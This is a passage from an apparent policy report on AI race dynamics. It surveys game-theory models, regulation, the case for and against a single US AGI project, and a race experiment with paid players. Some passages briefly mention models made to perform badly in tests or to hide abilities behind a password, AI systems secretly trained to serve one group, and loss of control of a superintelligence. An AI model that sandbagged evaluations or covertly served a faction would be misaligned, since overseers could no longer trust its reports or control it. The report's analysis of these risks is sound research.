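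A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose that AGI without a catastrophe is worth 1 to the firm that builds it and 0 to the others, that a catastrophe is worth −9 to every firm, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. A firm's expected payoff is then 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 if it wins and −1.8 if it loses. If nobody builds AGI, every firm gets 0, so they would all prefer that. But if somebody is going to build it, each firm would rather be the one that does.

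The critical number matters to governments because it determines whether giving every firm more resources makes AGI more or less dangerous. The extra resources always bring AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, the danger falls, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. If there are more, the danger rises.

A limit on computing power should therefore delay AGI in both cases but make it safer only in a crowded industry. In a concentrated industry, it would make AGI more dangerous. The delay could still be worth the added danger if safety research advances outside the competing firms, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but not if the firms do most of the safety research themselves and the limit leaves them less computing power for it.

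The same reversal means a government can't choose its policies one at a time. A limit that reduced the danger among many firms could increase it after a wave of mergers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. This would mean subsidising a small group of protected firms, which is close to what critics of intervention fear.

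Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also examine commitments. If one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all the firms may be better off. A promise alone is unlikely to convince competitors, since the firm could gain by breaking it. A government could make the promise credible by writing it into a licence or a contract.

Bueno de Mesquita thinks this helps explain why AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in development. Rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety. But a request for regulation doesn't show that a particular company has this motive, because a firm that wanted protection from new competitors might ask for many of the same rules.

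The fourth policy is a public project that puts safety before speed. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. A rival that everyone knows to be cautious gives the others a reason to slow down, much as a credible commitment by a private firm would. The project therefore need not contradict the result about fragmentation, even though it adds a competitor. The benefit depends on the project staying cautious even when it is losing.

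More competitors do not mean more danger in every model. Polborn (2025) analysed a race in which the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but each additional one makes all of them less reckless. Merging five firms into two would therefore make the race worse, although merging all five into one would end it. All the competitors choose the same level of activity, and the most reckless one alone determines which levels can last. A policy that restrained only the other firms would therefore leave out the one whose recklessness determines the outcome.

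Even a monopoly might develop AI too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three influences on whether a firm races: how heavily it discounts the future, how much of the danger falls on others, and competition with rivals. Merging all the firms removes only the competition. The remaining firm still discounts the future as heavily as before, and it has little reason to consider harm to outsiders unless the law makes it liable.

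### Punishing developers that take risks

A government can also punish firms that neglect safety, without trying to change the number of firms. *To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han and three colleagues, examines when this helps.

In this many-round race, a developer that ignores safety moves s times as fast, but one that ignores it throughout has a probability r of losing all its gains. Precautions also cost money. Developers share the income from their current products in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish the race also wins a much larger prize. A simple regulator catches careless developers in some rounds and takes away their income from those rounds.

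Developers follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditional. Conditional developers start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers who tend to imitate the more successful among them rather than calculate the best strategy, and work out which strategy prevails in the long run.

The results depend on how long the race is. In the main example of a short race, the prize works out to 100 per round, while product income is only 4 per round. In a race of a million rounds, the same prize works out to 0.01 per round, so developers care mainly about their current products.

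Take a short race in which ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Two unsafe developers reach the prize 1.5 times as quickly as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − r. As a pair, they would do better to be safe if s(1 − r) is less than 1, and so if

r > 1 − 1/s, or 33%

Imitation leads to a different threshold. Suppose that a developer is equally likely to meet a safe rival or an unsafe one. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, an average of one quarter. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, an average of three quarters. It also gets there 1.5 times as fast, but keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − r. Safety therefore spreads only if 3s(1 − r) is less than 1, and so if

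r > 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%

| Risk of a setback | What developers do | What would pay them best together | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Ignore safety | Ignoring safety | Makes them worse off |
| 33% to 78% | Ignore safety | Being safe | Makes them better off |
| Above 78% | Follow precautions | Being safe | Little or none |

With five developers instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include a developer that ignores safety and wins. The lower threshold stays at 33%. Regulation is therefore useful over a wider range of risks when there are more developers, which fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding about fragmentation.

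The kind of penalty matters as much as the decision to punish. Neither threshold depends on how often the regulator catches careless developers, because a round's income is tiny compared with the prize. This holds even if a developer that is caught loses its product income in every later round. To change behaviour in a short race, a penalty has to affect the prize itself, for example by letting the regulator block the finished system. Conditional developers offer no protection either, because by the time they respond to an unsafe rival, the rival is one round ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize.

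In a long race, the results depend mostly on how often unsafe developers are caught and very little on their speed advantage. Suppose two developers split a product income of 4 each round, and precautions cost each safe developer 1. Two safe developers then earn 1 each per round. Without a regulator, two unsafe developers earn 2 each if they avoid a setback, so they earn more on average than two safe ones when r, the probability of a setback, is below 50%. A regulator that catches unsafe developers half the time reduces their earnings to 1.5 each, which lowers the threshold to 33%. But with this much monitoring, safe behaviour spreads however small the risk is. When r is below 33%, developers are therefore more careful than is best for them as a group, and Han and colleagues conclude that the regulator should monitor less.

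They find a similar excess of caution without any regulator. Conditional developers hold out against unsafe ones once r exceeds 25%, although the group would do better taking risks until r reaches 50%. The two thresholds differ because the payoff formula includes no risk of setbacks for a conditional developer that meets an unsafe one, even though the conditional developer ignores safety in every round after the first. If it ran the same risk as its rival, it would hold out only above 50%, and the thresholds would match.

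A larger problem is that "welfare" here means the average payoff of the developers. An extension of the model includes harm from a setback to the careless developer's competitors, but not to the public. If each setback did nine times as much harm to the public as to the developer, ignoring safety in the short race would be best only for risks below about 3%, rather than below 33%. The advice to tolerate or encourage risk-taking therefore suits products whose failures mainly hurt their makers, but gives no reason to tolerate a similar risk of a disaster that would kill bystanders.

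In these calculations, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated the race on networks instead. On a grid where each developer competes with four neighbours, the results were similar. When a few developers had many connections and most had only a few, unsafe behaviour became rarer under almost all conditions, including many in which regulation had seemed necessary.

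They suggest that a government could influence the whole population by intervening with a small minority. This is encouraging for the wider AI industry, where thousands of companies watch a few prominent ones. It is less relevant to frontier developers, who are few and nearly all compete with one another.

### States that fall behind

When governments are the competitors, no one can fine them. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines when a state will use a dangerous technology before learning how to control it.

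Two states each have one of three levels of knowledge, with a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The more capable version is more likely to win the contest and more likely to cause a disaster. At the highest level of knowledge, a state can win without any risk. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity. Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster.

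Whether a trailing state gambles depends on how well its inferior technology works as well as on enmity. Stafford and colleagues multiply enmity by the chance that one attempt with the weaker technology settles the contest. Under the conditions they analyse, this product determines which of three patterns appears:

- If it is low, neither state deploys anything until one of them can do so safely.
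- If it is moderate, the trailing state waits until it catches up. The danger is then greatest when the states are level, because both deploy.
- If it is high, the trailing state gambles on the best technology it has. The danger falls if it catches up, because it can then build something equally capable at less risk.

The most dangerous laggard is a hostile state that still has a realistic chance of winning, because the gamble makes sense only when enmity and performance are both high enough. An ally that doesn't much mind losing won't take the risk, however good its technology, and neither will a bitter enemy whose technology has almost no chance of success.

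In Roussel and colleagues' model, states are most likely to race when they are nearly level, and racing is equally dangerous for everyone. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, a state that catches up also learns how to make a given capability safer. Parity is therefore less worrying when a rival reaches it through its own research than when the rival steals a finished system it doesn't understand how to control.

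A leading government can use export controls on advanced chips to keep a rival behind, but the model does not imply that this is generally safer. The rival may give up if the controls leave it no hope of winning, but it could gamble if they only slow it down and it can still deploy something effective. The gamble becomes more attractive if the controls also increase enmity.

Stafford and colleagues warn against reading the model simply as a case for helping a laggard catch up. They think it may work better to reduce enmity through institutions that build trust, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both states from deploying the technology.

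Paying for safety research looks like the least controversial thing a government could do, but it can also backfire. If a technology becomes somewhat safer, a state that had held back may decide to use it. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. The following pattern comes from their example with an enmity of 0.3, where one state starts ahead and the safer version carries a 5% risk of disaster at each attempt:

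| Risk of the most capable version, per attempt | Leading state | Trailing state | Both, if they draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Deploys its most capable version | Deploys its most capable version | Deploy their most capable version |
| About 17% to 20% | Deploys the safer version | Waits | Deploy their most capable version |
| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Deploy the safer version |

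A research programme that lowered the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would raise the total danger, because both states would then accept a gamble they had refused at 21%. Lowering the risk from 16% to 8% would reduce the total danger, because at 16% the states already deploy their most capable versions at every stage.

A severe trade-off between safety and performance therefore discourages states from deploying the most capable version but makes each deployment more dangerous. When enmity between states is higher, they accept larger risks to begin with, so safety research is more likely to help. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until the findings would substantially reduce the danger, or should work on making a less powerful version safe enough to replace the riskier one.

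The exact percentages come from one set of assumptions. They also describe a best case, because Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium whenever there are several. Without enough trust, both states might deploy the riskiest version at levels of danger where the table shows them waiting.

### Fewer competitors but greater enmity

A government that merges its private developers into one project may change both the number of competitors and the enmity between them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing both, and they mention joint projects as one way to reduce enmity. That makes sense when rivals join the same project, but if two countries each merge their own companies, they create two national projects whose governments may fear defeat far more than the companies did.

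Armstrong's formula gives an idea of how these effects compare, although he and his co-authors did not apply it to this case. Suppose that every team knows every capability and that μ is 1, so corner-cutting is very effective. With n teams and enmity e, the average risk of disaster is

1 − [1 − (1 − e)ⁿ⁺¹] / [e(n + 1)]

For five firms with an enmity of 0.5, the fraction is 0.984/3, which leaves a risk of 67.2%. For two national projects with an enmity of 1, it is 1/3, which leaves 66.7%. Replacing the five firms with two national projects therefore reduces the risk by half a percentage point.

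| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five competitors | 67.2% | 83.3% |
| Two competitors | 41.7% | 66.7% |

If enmity had stayed at 0.5, the mergers would have cut the risk by about 25 percentage points, but the increase in enmity adds 25 points back. Changing μ makes little difference. At μ = 2, where skill matters more, the risk is 45% with five firms and 42% with two hostile projects. Mergers reduce the risk more if no team knows anyone's capability. With μ at 1, the risk then falls from 60% to 50% despite the greater enmity.

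These figures may understate the risk after the mergers, because the formula gives a merged project no more capability than a single firm would have. Suppose instead that three of the five firms form one project and two form the other, and that each project is as capable as its strongest member. The two projects will then tend to be strong and close in capability. The average gap between them is a quarter, compared with a third for two teams drawn at random, and the risk at an enmity of 1 is 75%, which is higher than it was with five firms. Had enmity stayed at 0.5, the same mergers would have lowered the risk to 53%.

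These enmity values are invented, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. With the original formula, if enmity rose from 0.5 to only 0.75, the two projects would still be safer than the five firms, with a risk of 56%. If the firms began with an enmity of 0.3, their risk would be 51%, and two projects with an enmity of 1 would clearly be worse. Nobody has measured how enmity between companies compares with enmity between governments, so the model cannot show whether national consolidation is wise, but it does show that risk depends on more than the number of competitors.

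Disaster can also be certain with only two competitors. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that make a technology more dangerous as they develop it. Stopping would remove all further risk of disaster, and the firms could keep earning from what they had already built. Yet when trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. They note that the model may apply to countries such as the United States and China. If a government merged its firms and this reduced trust abroad, it could therefore lose more than it gained.

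### Politics, enforcement and officials

Most of these models treat an intervention as a change in a number. A government reduces the number of firms, raises the chance of detection or lowers a technology's risk, and the competitors respond. The models leave out the political process of getting the intervention adopted, such as persuading a legislature.

Real firms can lobby against a rule or help write it, and consolidation may leave fewer firms with more money and influence. Competition also affects what governments are willing to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. A close race may therefore make a binding rule more valuable but also harder to pass.

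*To regulate or not* also makes enforcement too easy. Its regulator catches careless developers with a fixed probability, at no cost, and never accuses a careful one. Developers in the model don't hide their conduct or move abroad. In practice, a government with authority over only some competitors might slow those and help the rest.

Tan finds that successful inspection of AGI research slows the race during development but creates instability near the end, when a competitor may try to break away. An agreement could therefore work well for years and then fail when the stakes are highest.

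The model of competing states leaves out another major form of intervention, government spending to speed up AI development. Stafford and colleagues give both states a fixed rate of progress that spending cannot raise. Their results describe how a state uses what it knows, so they cannot show whether subsidies for one country's developers would provoke a rival country to match them.

The public project improves matters in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but they assume that it is cautious. In a real project, officials would decide whether to stay cautious while a competitor pulled ahead, and they might personally gain more from a visible victory than they would lose from a disaster after they left office.

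The earlier calculation of when to pause shows how much this could matter. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country should prefer a mutual pause to building alone once the risk exceeds 10%. An official who counts only a third of the disaster's harm would keep building until the risk exceeded 25%. Officials could also be biased toward caution. One who expected to be blamed for a disaster, and so counted its harm double, would want to pause at about 5%.

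## Arguments for and against a single government-led AI project

A government could also try to end the race at home by bringing the country's leading AI developers, or at least their chips and researchers, into one centralised project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists three ways the United States could create such a project: nationalise its AI companies, start its own project, or partner with private firms. Most of the debate is about the United States, with China as the rival, and about AGI and superintelligence rather than today's AI products.

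### The case for one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single government-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays that called it "The Project". *The Manhattan Trap* quotes his prediction that those who have superintelligence will "wield complete dominance over those who don't". He also feared that an authoritarian state could use superintelligence to make its rule permanent. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission, recommended a similar programme in 2024, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

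Aschenbrenner also made a safety argument. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he wanted the United States to be far enough ahead to "cash in" part of its lead by slowing down for extra alignment work once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. It could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. This argument matters most for the present question because it should appeal to people who fear losing control of AI as well as to those who fear China.

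A single project is supposed to stop American firms from racing one another, give the government one organisation to protect from spies, and lengthen the lead over China by pooling the firms' chips. Barnett and Scher oppose a national project, but they acknowledge that it could let the government apply safeguards to all frontier development at once and keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. They add that the government would have fewer developers to coordinate if it later decided to halt development.

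In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), a self-described rough research note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson agree that merging all Western projects would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could still compete. The alternative might also be several well-regulated companies rather than an unregulated race. Competing companies have incentives, which a monopoly would lack, to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research.

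The effect on security is harder to judge. One project would give attackers fewer security systems to break, and would have more money and government help to defend them. But it would be a more valuable target, so other states would probably attack it sooner and try harder. A very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. Forethought thinks centralising would do more to keep AI models from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them.

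Some people support a single project because they think the country will end up with one anyway and should start early enough to design it well. Rising training costs favour fewer projects. However, if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. National security gives the government a reason to get involved, but it could do this through defence contracts, as it does with aircraft makers.

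### Would a longer lead leave time to pause?

A country that is far ahead can slow down without losing first place. Speeding up American development now could therefore reduce racing later. The invented figures below show when this works. Suppose that separate American firms would build human-level AI in month 24 and China in month 30, and that pooling the firms' chips would save the United States six months.

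| | US builds human-level AI | China builds it | Longest US pause before China catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate US firms | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| One US project, no Chinese response | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| One US project, and China speeds up | Month 18 | Month 22 | 4 months |

If China doesn't respond, the project doubles the possible pause. But if the United States used its whole lead, it would move beyond human-level AI in month 30, just as it could have done without the project. Pooling the chips therefore adds no time overall, but moves six months from before human-level AI to after it.

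Those months may be more useful later. Forethought considers the period between human-level AI and superintelligence particularly valuable for safety work, and researchers would then have more capable systems to study and to help them. But they would have had less time with every earlier system. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have with AI at each level of capability. Much of the necessary preparation is also social, such as passing laws or reaching an agreement with China, and better AI models can't do most of it.

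In the third row, China brings its own project forward by eight months. The possible pause is then shorter than with separate firms, and the world has eight fewer months to prepare. Centralising lengthens the lead only if it saves the United States more time than China gains by responding. China may not have enough advanced chips to speed up much, or it may merge its developers faster than the United States does. The American project could also lose time to bureaucracy, a narrower range of ideas, or Chinese countermeasures such as a blockade of Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

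A theft could erase most of the lead at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the highest level means an organisation can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They wrote in 2025 that observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and that even level 4 would be hard to reach within a few months.

A government must also know how large its lead is. Barnett and Scher note that a rival can make its models perform badly in tests or hide their abilities behind a password. A secret project might not be available for testing at all. A government that overestimates its lead could pause for too long and fall behind. Officials who plan for the worst case will tend to underestimate the lead, and so could decide not to pause at all.

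Even a government with a large and certain lead may be unwilling to use it to stop development when safety requires it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as developers stay within the range that safety research can handle. Tests can show developers that they are about to leave this range, but that helps little if they cannot or will not stop. A government that has justified a project by the need to beat China may find stopping politically harder than before, despite its longer lead. Barnett and Scher add that a rushed project is less likely to notice problems.

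Enmity can also cancel the safety benefit of a lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum. A national project that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the leader no safer.

Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on a good outcome after the pause, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that he doesn't explain how the United States would turn its lead into a safety regime. China would have to not attack while the United States built superintelligence. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. American leaders would also have to want a safety regime, and the paper finds little sign of this in the Trump administration's pursuit of "global AI dominance".

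### Why racing may defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts the two main assumptions behind a race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. It argues that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race.

The danger of war follows most directly. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have good reason to stop the project before it succeeded. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyber or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a significant risk of this:

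- The rival doesn't realise what is at stake. But then nobody needs to race against it.
- The project stays secret. This is unlikely, because other states can monitor its construction, energy use, supplies and researchers.
- The rival expects to win. But then the race is very close, and neither side can spare time for safety.

The risk of a rival attacking is a serious problem for the argument that a single project could use its lead to pause. A lead long enough for a safe pause may also convince the rival that it is going to lose, and the pause gives it time to attack. Good security creates a similar difficulty, because it makes it harder for China to keep up by stealing the project's research and so leaves it fewer alternatives to force.

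*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also opposes a race but is more doubtful that one would lead to war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking another nuclear power over a technology that still looks harmless. An attack would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis when it thought the balance of power was at stake.

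Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes this more likely and more harmful. The harm would be greater because the system could defeat any army. Loss of control would also be more likely, since the country would need its AI to improve too quickly for others to keep up, leaving its own researchers little time to adapt their methods of control. A slower route to dominance is possible, but rivals would have warning, and the technology would probably spread to them along the way.

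The third danger is that the few people who controlled a system that could dominate other countries could use it to dominate their own, which would make a coup much easier. A race makes this worse because the project has to be fast and secret, which leaves little room for public oversight. Forethought also warns that somebody could train a single project's AI systems to secretly serve one person or group, and no competing company would have the expertise and the incentive to expose this.

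Barnett and Scher are less sure that several companies would spread power more widely. They expect AI to create great economic inequality regardless of the number of developers. They also note that someone who wanted to seize power could still use tools such as extortion. They call the net effect unclear.

*The Manhattan Trap* examines a state that races to superintelligence, but it leaves open how this compares with the alternative, which may be private companies trying to build the same thing. If superintelligence itself would frighten China into attacking, an American company close to building it should be nearly as frightening as an American agency. One of the statements that Katzke and Futerman expect to alarm China came from a private company, Anthropic, whose CEO Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

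Barnett and Scher suggest that China may regard private development as ordinary business, whereas a national project would be an open sign that the United States wanted to disempower it. But they doubt that this difference will last, because they expect governments to become more involved as AI grows in military and economic importance. Centralising would therefore increase China's alarm, and perhaps cause it earlier, but would not create the whole danger of a race to superintelligence.

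### Could restraint work instead?

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of why a cautious government might build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of the system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers these outcomes equally disastrous and only wants to survive, it will build. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building to less than 10% would reverse the decision, so even inspections that are far from perfect could be worthwhile.

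The paper's illustrative payoffs for the stag hunt lead to the same conclusion. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the probability that the other side will hold back, a state should hold back too when

10p > 2p + (1 − p), and so when p > 1/9

It needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will show restraint, compared with two thirds in the stag hunt at the start of the report. The difference comes almost entirely from the value of 10 assigned to mutual restraint. Someone who thinks superintelligence is fairly safe, or that delay would lead to many deaths, would assign a smaller value and need much more confidence.

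Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this would defeat any attempt to control AI in general, since armies and businesses use similar systems. A project to build superintelligence should be easier to single out, because it would need enormous data centres that other countries can see. This advantage would disappear if developers learned to spread training over many small sites or to use far fewer chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, so an agreement based on watching large data centres might be only a temporary solution.

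Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their case by revising the prisoner's dilemma they attribute to advocates of racing, which appears at the start of the report. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because even the winner may not be far enough ahead to dominate the loser.

These changes are not enough to make caution the better choice. If the rival is cautious, a state now gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by being cautious. Even slight doubt that the rival will be cautious would therefore lead the state to race.

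Their argument also depends on the claim that a state can make its rival less likely to race by holding back. Suppose there is a 10% chance that China would hold back if the United States raced. Racing is then worth 1.2 to the United States, and holding back is worth more only if it raises the chance that China will hold back above 40%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give other reasons for restraint. Cooperation could bring benefits such as joint safety research, and human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would make mutual racing worth less than 1. But they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. Advocates of a national project worry most about this case, so the two sides disagree more about how far American choices influence China than about the dangers of racing.

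A national project would be highly visible, and China might take it as proof that restraint was pointless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, reports that China's public statements and behaviour do not obviously suggest that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If China is behaving the same way in private, there may be no race yet, and an American project meant to win one could start it.

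### How much argument can settle

Barnett and Scher rate several possible futures on four kinds of risk. "Lock-in" means a lasting bad outcome such as a global authoritarian regime.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

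By these ratings, a national project lowers the risk of misuse but raises the risks of war and lock-in, and the risk of losing control is high either way. Barnett and Scher also identify seven ways the project could fail: too small a lead, the spread of dangerous capabilities, war, technical limits, misaligned AI, no decisive advantage at the end, and bad government. If the project had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each, it would have only a 48% chance of avoiding all seven. But a similar calculation would count against an international halt, which also needs many things to go right.

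The ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher are not neutral. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they believe that present trends are likely to lead to extinction and that a halt is the most credible way to avoid it. The critical papers also do not independently confirm one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* shares two of its three authors with *Against racing to AGI*, and both papers draw on *The Manhattan Trap*.

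Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought think that one project would probably reduce racing between Western companies and concentrate power more, but they can't tell how large either effect would be. They also can't tell whether the effects on racing between the United States and China, and on security, would be good or bad. They conclude that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

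Their tentative best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good. They expect China to respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal American models, and they think regulation could control much of the racing between Western companies. But their main reason is the danger of concentrated power, which they weigh heavily partly because they put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. A reader who thinks that risk is 50% could accept nearly all of their analysis and still want one project, if it seemed likely to make a long pause possible.

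Reasoning of this kind can expose missing steps, for example that a faster American project might not lengthen the lead and that a longer lead might not result in a pause. It can also identify the facts that would settle the matter, above all how much China would speed up in response and whether a president would stop a project that was winning, but it cannot establish them. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion is stronger because they argue from their opponents' assumptions, but for the same reason it has little relevance to someone who wants a national project for its economic benefits and doubts that superintelligence would bring military dominance.

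Hadshar and Davidson think that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several. Several companies could continue developing AI but need a central body's approval to train much more capable models. This would restrain the domestic race without giving one organisation control of the technology. But it would require a competent regulator, and a government that would run a single project badly might well regulate several badly too.

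### Which safeguards would survive pressure to win?

Hadshar and Davidson propose limiting what a single project may do. It could carry out only safety testing and the initial, most expensive stage of training. It would then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The law could limit the project's ties to the rest of the government and forbid it from making money, buying advertising, investing in the media or lobbying politicians. The project could also be required to disclose what its systems can do and how dangerous it believes they are.

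Barnett and Scher focus on how to keep the project cautious, and present their suggestions as research questions. Leaders could commit in advance to stopping if tests revealed particular dangers. The project could protect whistleblowers, let outsiders verify that it kept its commitments, and rehearse emergencies. It could also be required to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a step is safe, before each major step. Civilian advisers and public input might make the project less likely to race.

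No country has tried these safeguards on an AGI project, so the last column below is inferred from the incentives a race would create.

| Safeguard | Cost to a project that wants to win | Likely effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against theft | Some speed, but it preserves the lead | Officials keep it |
| Monitoring the project's own AI systems | Small at first, larger as the systems do more of the work | Officials keep it until it slows them down |
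| Sharing models with private companies | May help rivals to copy them | Officials delay or restrict access |
| Outside verification and whistleblowing | Exposes secrets and mistakes | Officials invoke secrecy |
| Safety cases and agreed stopping points | Can halt the project when it is closest to winning | Officials lower the standard or dispute the evidence |
| Limits on political and commercial activity | Little speed, but some influence | Officials seek exceptions |

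The safeguards most likely to survive in a government-led project are those that also help it win. These mainly protect the project from foreign spies and from AI failures that are obvious early on. Safeguards that would make officials stop development, or let outsiders see that they should, are the most vulnerable to pressure. The argument that a longer lead creates time to pause depends on these more vulnerable safeguards.

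A monopoly makes the problem worse because a single project can withdraw access to its best models without losing customers to rivals. Safeguards for a centralised project therefore depend on policy, as Forethought observes, and leaders can reverse a policy more easily than they can escape competition. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a convincing account of what would make a project respect its limits once it was very powerful.

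Officials could reduce the pressure by choosing a more limited goal. Barnett and Scher suggest that a project might aim at one specific strategic capability, rather than building superintelligence first and deciding how to use it afterwards. This could keep its systems less intelligent and easier to control. However, they don't specify the capability, and a government that feared a rival's superintelligence might not consider a narrower system enough.

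Another approach is to give people who would not benefit from the project's success the power to stop it. For example, a legislature could release money in stages and require a safety case each time. This would work better than a promise by the project's leaders, although legislators who fear China may be just as reluctant to stop. Barnett and Scher point out that turning the project into an effort to halt AI development worldwide could require the people in charge to give up their power.

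An agreement with China, backed by inspections, would be harder to abandon quietly, because China would have its own reasons to object. It would also relieve the pressure that threatens the other safeguards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* proposes giving alignment research away, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. This is a smaller step and needs no agreement. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because those devices made existing weapons safer, whereas a partial solution to alignment could lead to risk compensation, as in Stafford and colleagues' model.

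## Experiments and simulation games

The models and strategic arguments depend on assumptions about how competitors react to one another. Researchers can test some of these assumptions by paying people to play a simplified race or by asking experts to act out a more detailed one.

### A race for small sums of money

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They turned the many-round race from *To regulate or not* into a two-player game and recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each player ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps, and then saw each other's choice.

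Players earned points worth 2p each. In each round, both players got 1 point if they both chose Safe and 2 points if they both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These amounts were small compared with the 100-point prize for the player who had gone furthest by the end. Players who tied split the prize. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races should last nine rounds on average.

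Choosing Unsafe development raised the risk that the winner or tied winners would suffer a setback at the end and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds ran a 20% risk.

The rules imply the following average earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in all nine rounds:

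| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the table is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the rival and both earn most when both choose Safe. But players could change course during the race, and a tiny lead won the whole prize, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A player could therefore beat a rival who always chose Safe by choosing Unsafe in just one of the nine rounds. Even when the maximum risk was 90%, this carried only a 10% risk of a setback and raised average earnings from 59 points to 99.

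### What the players did

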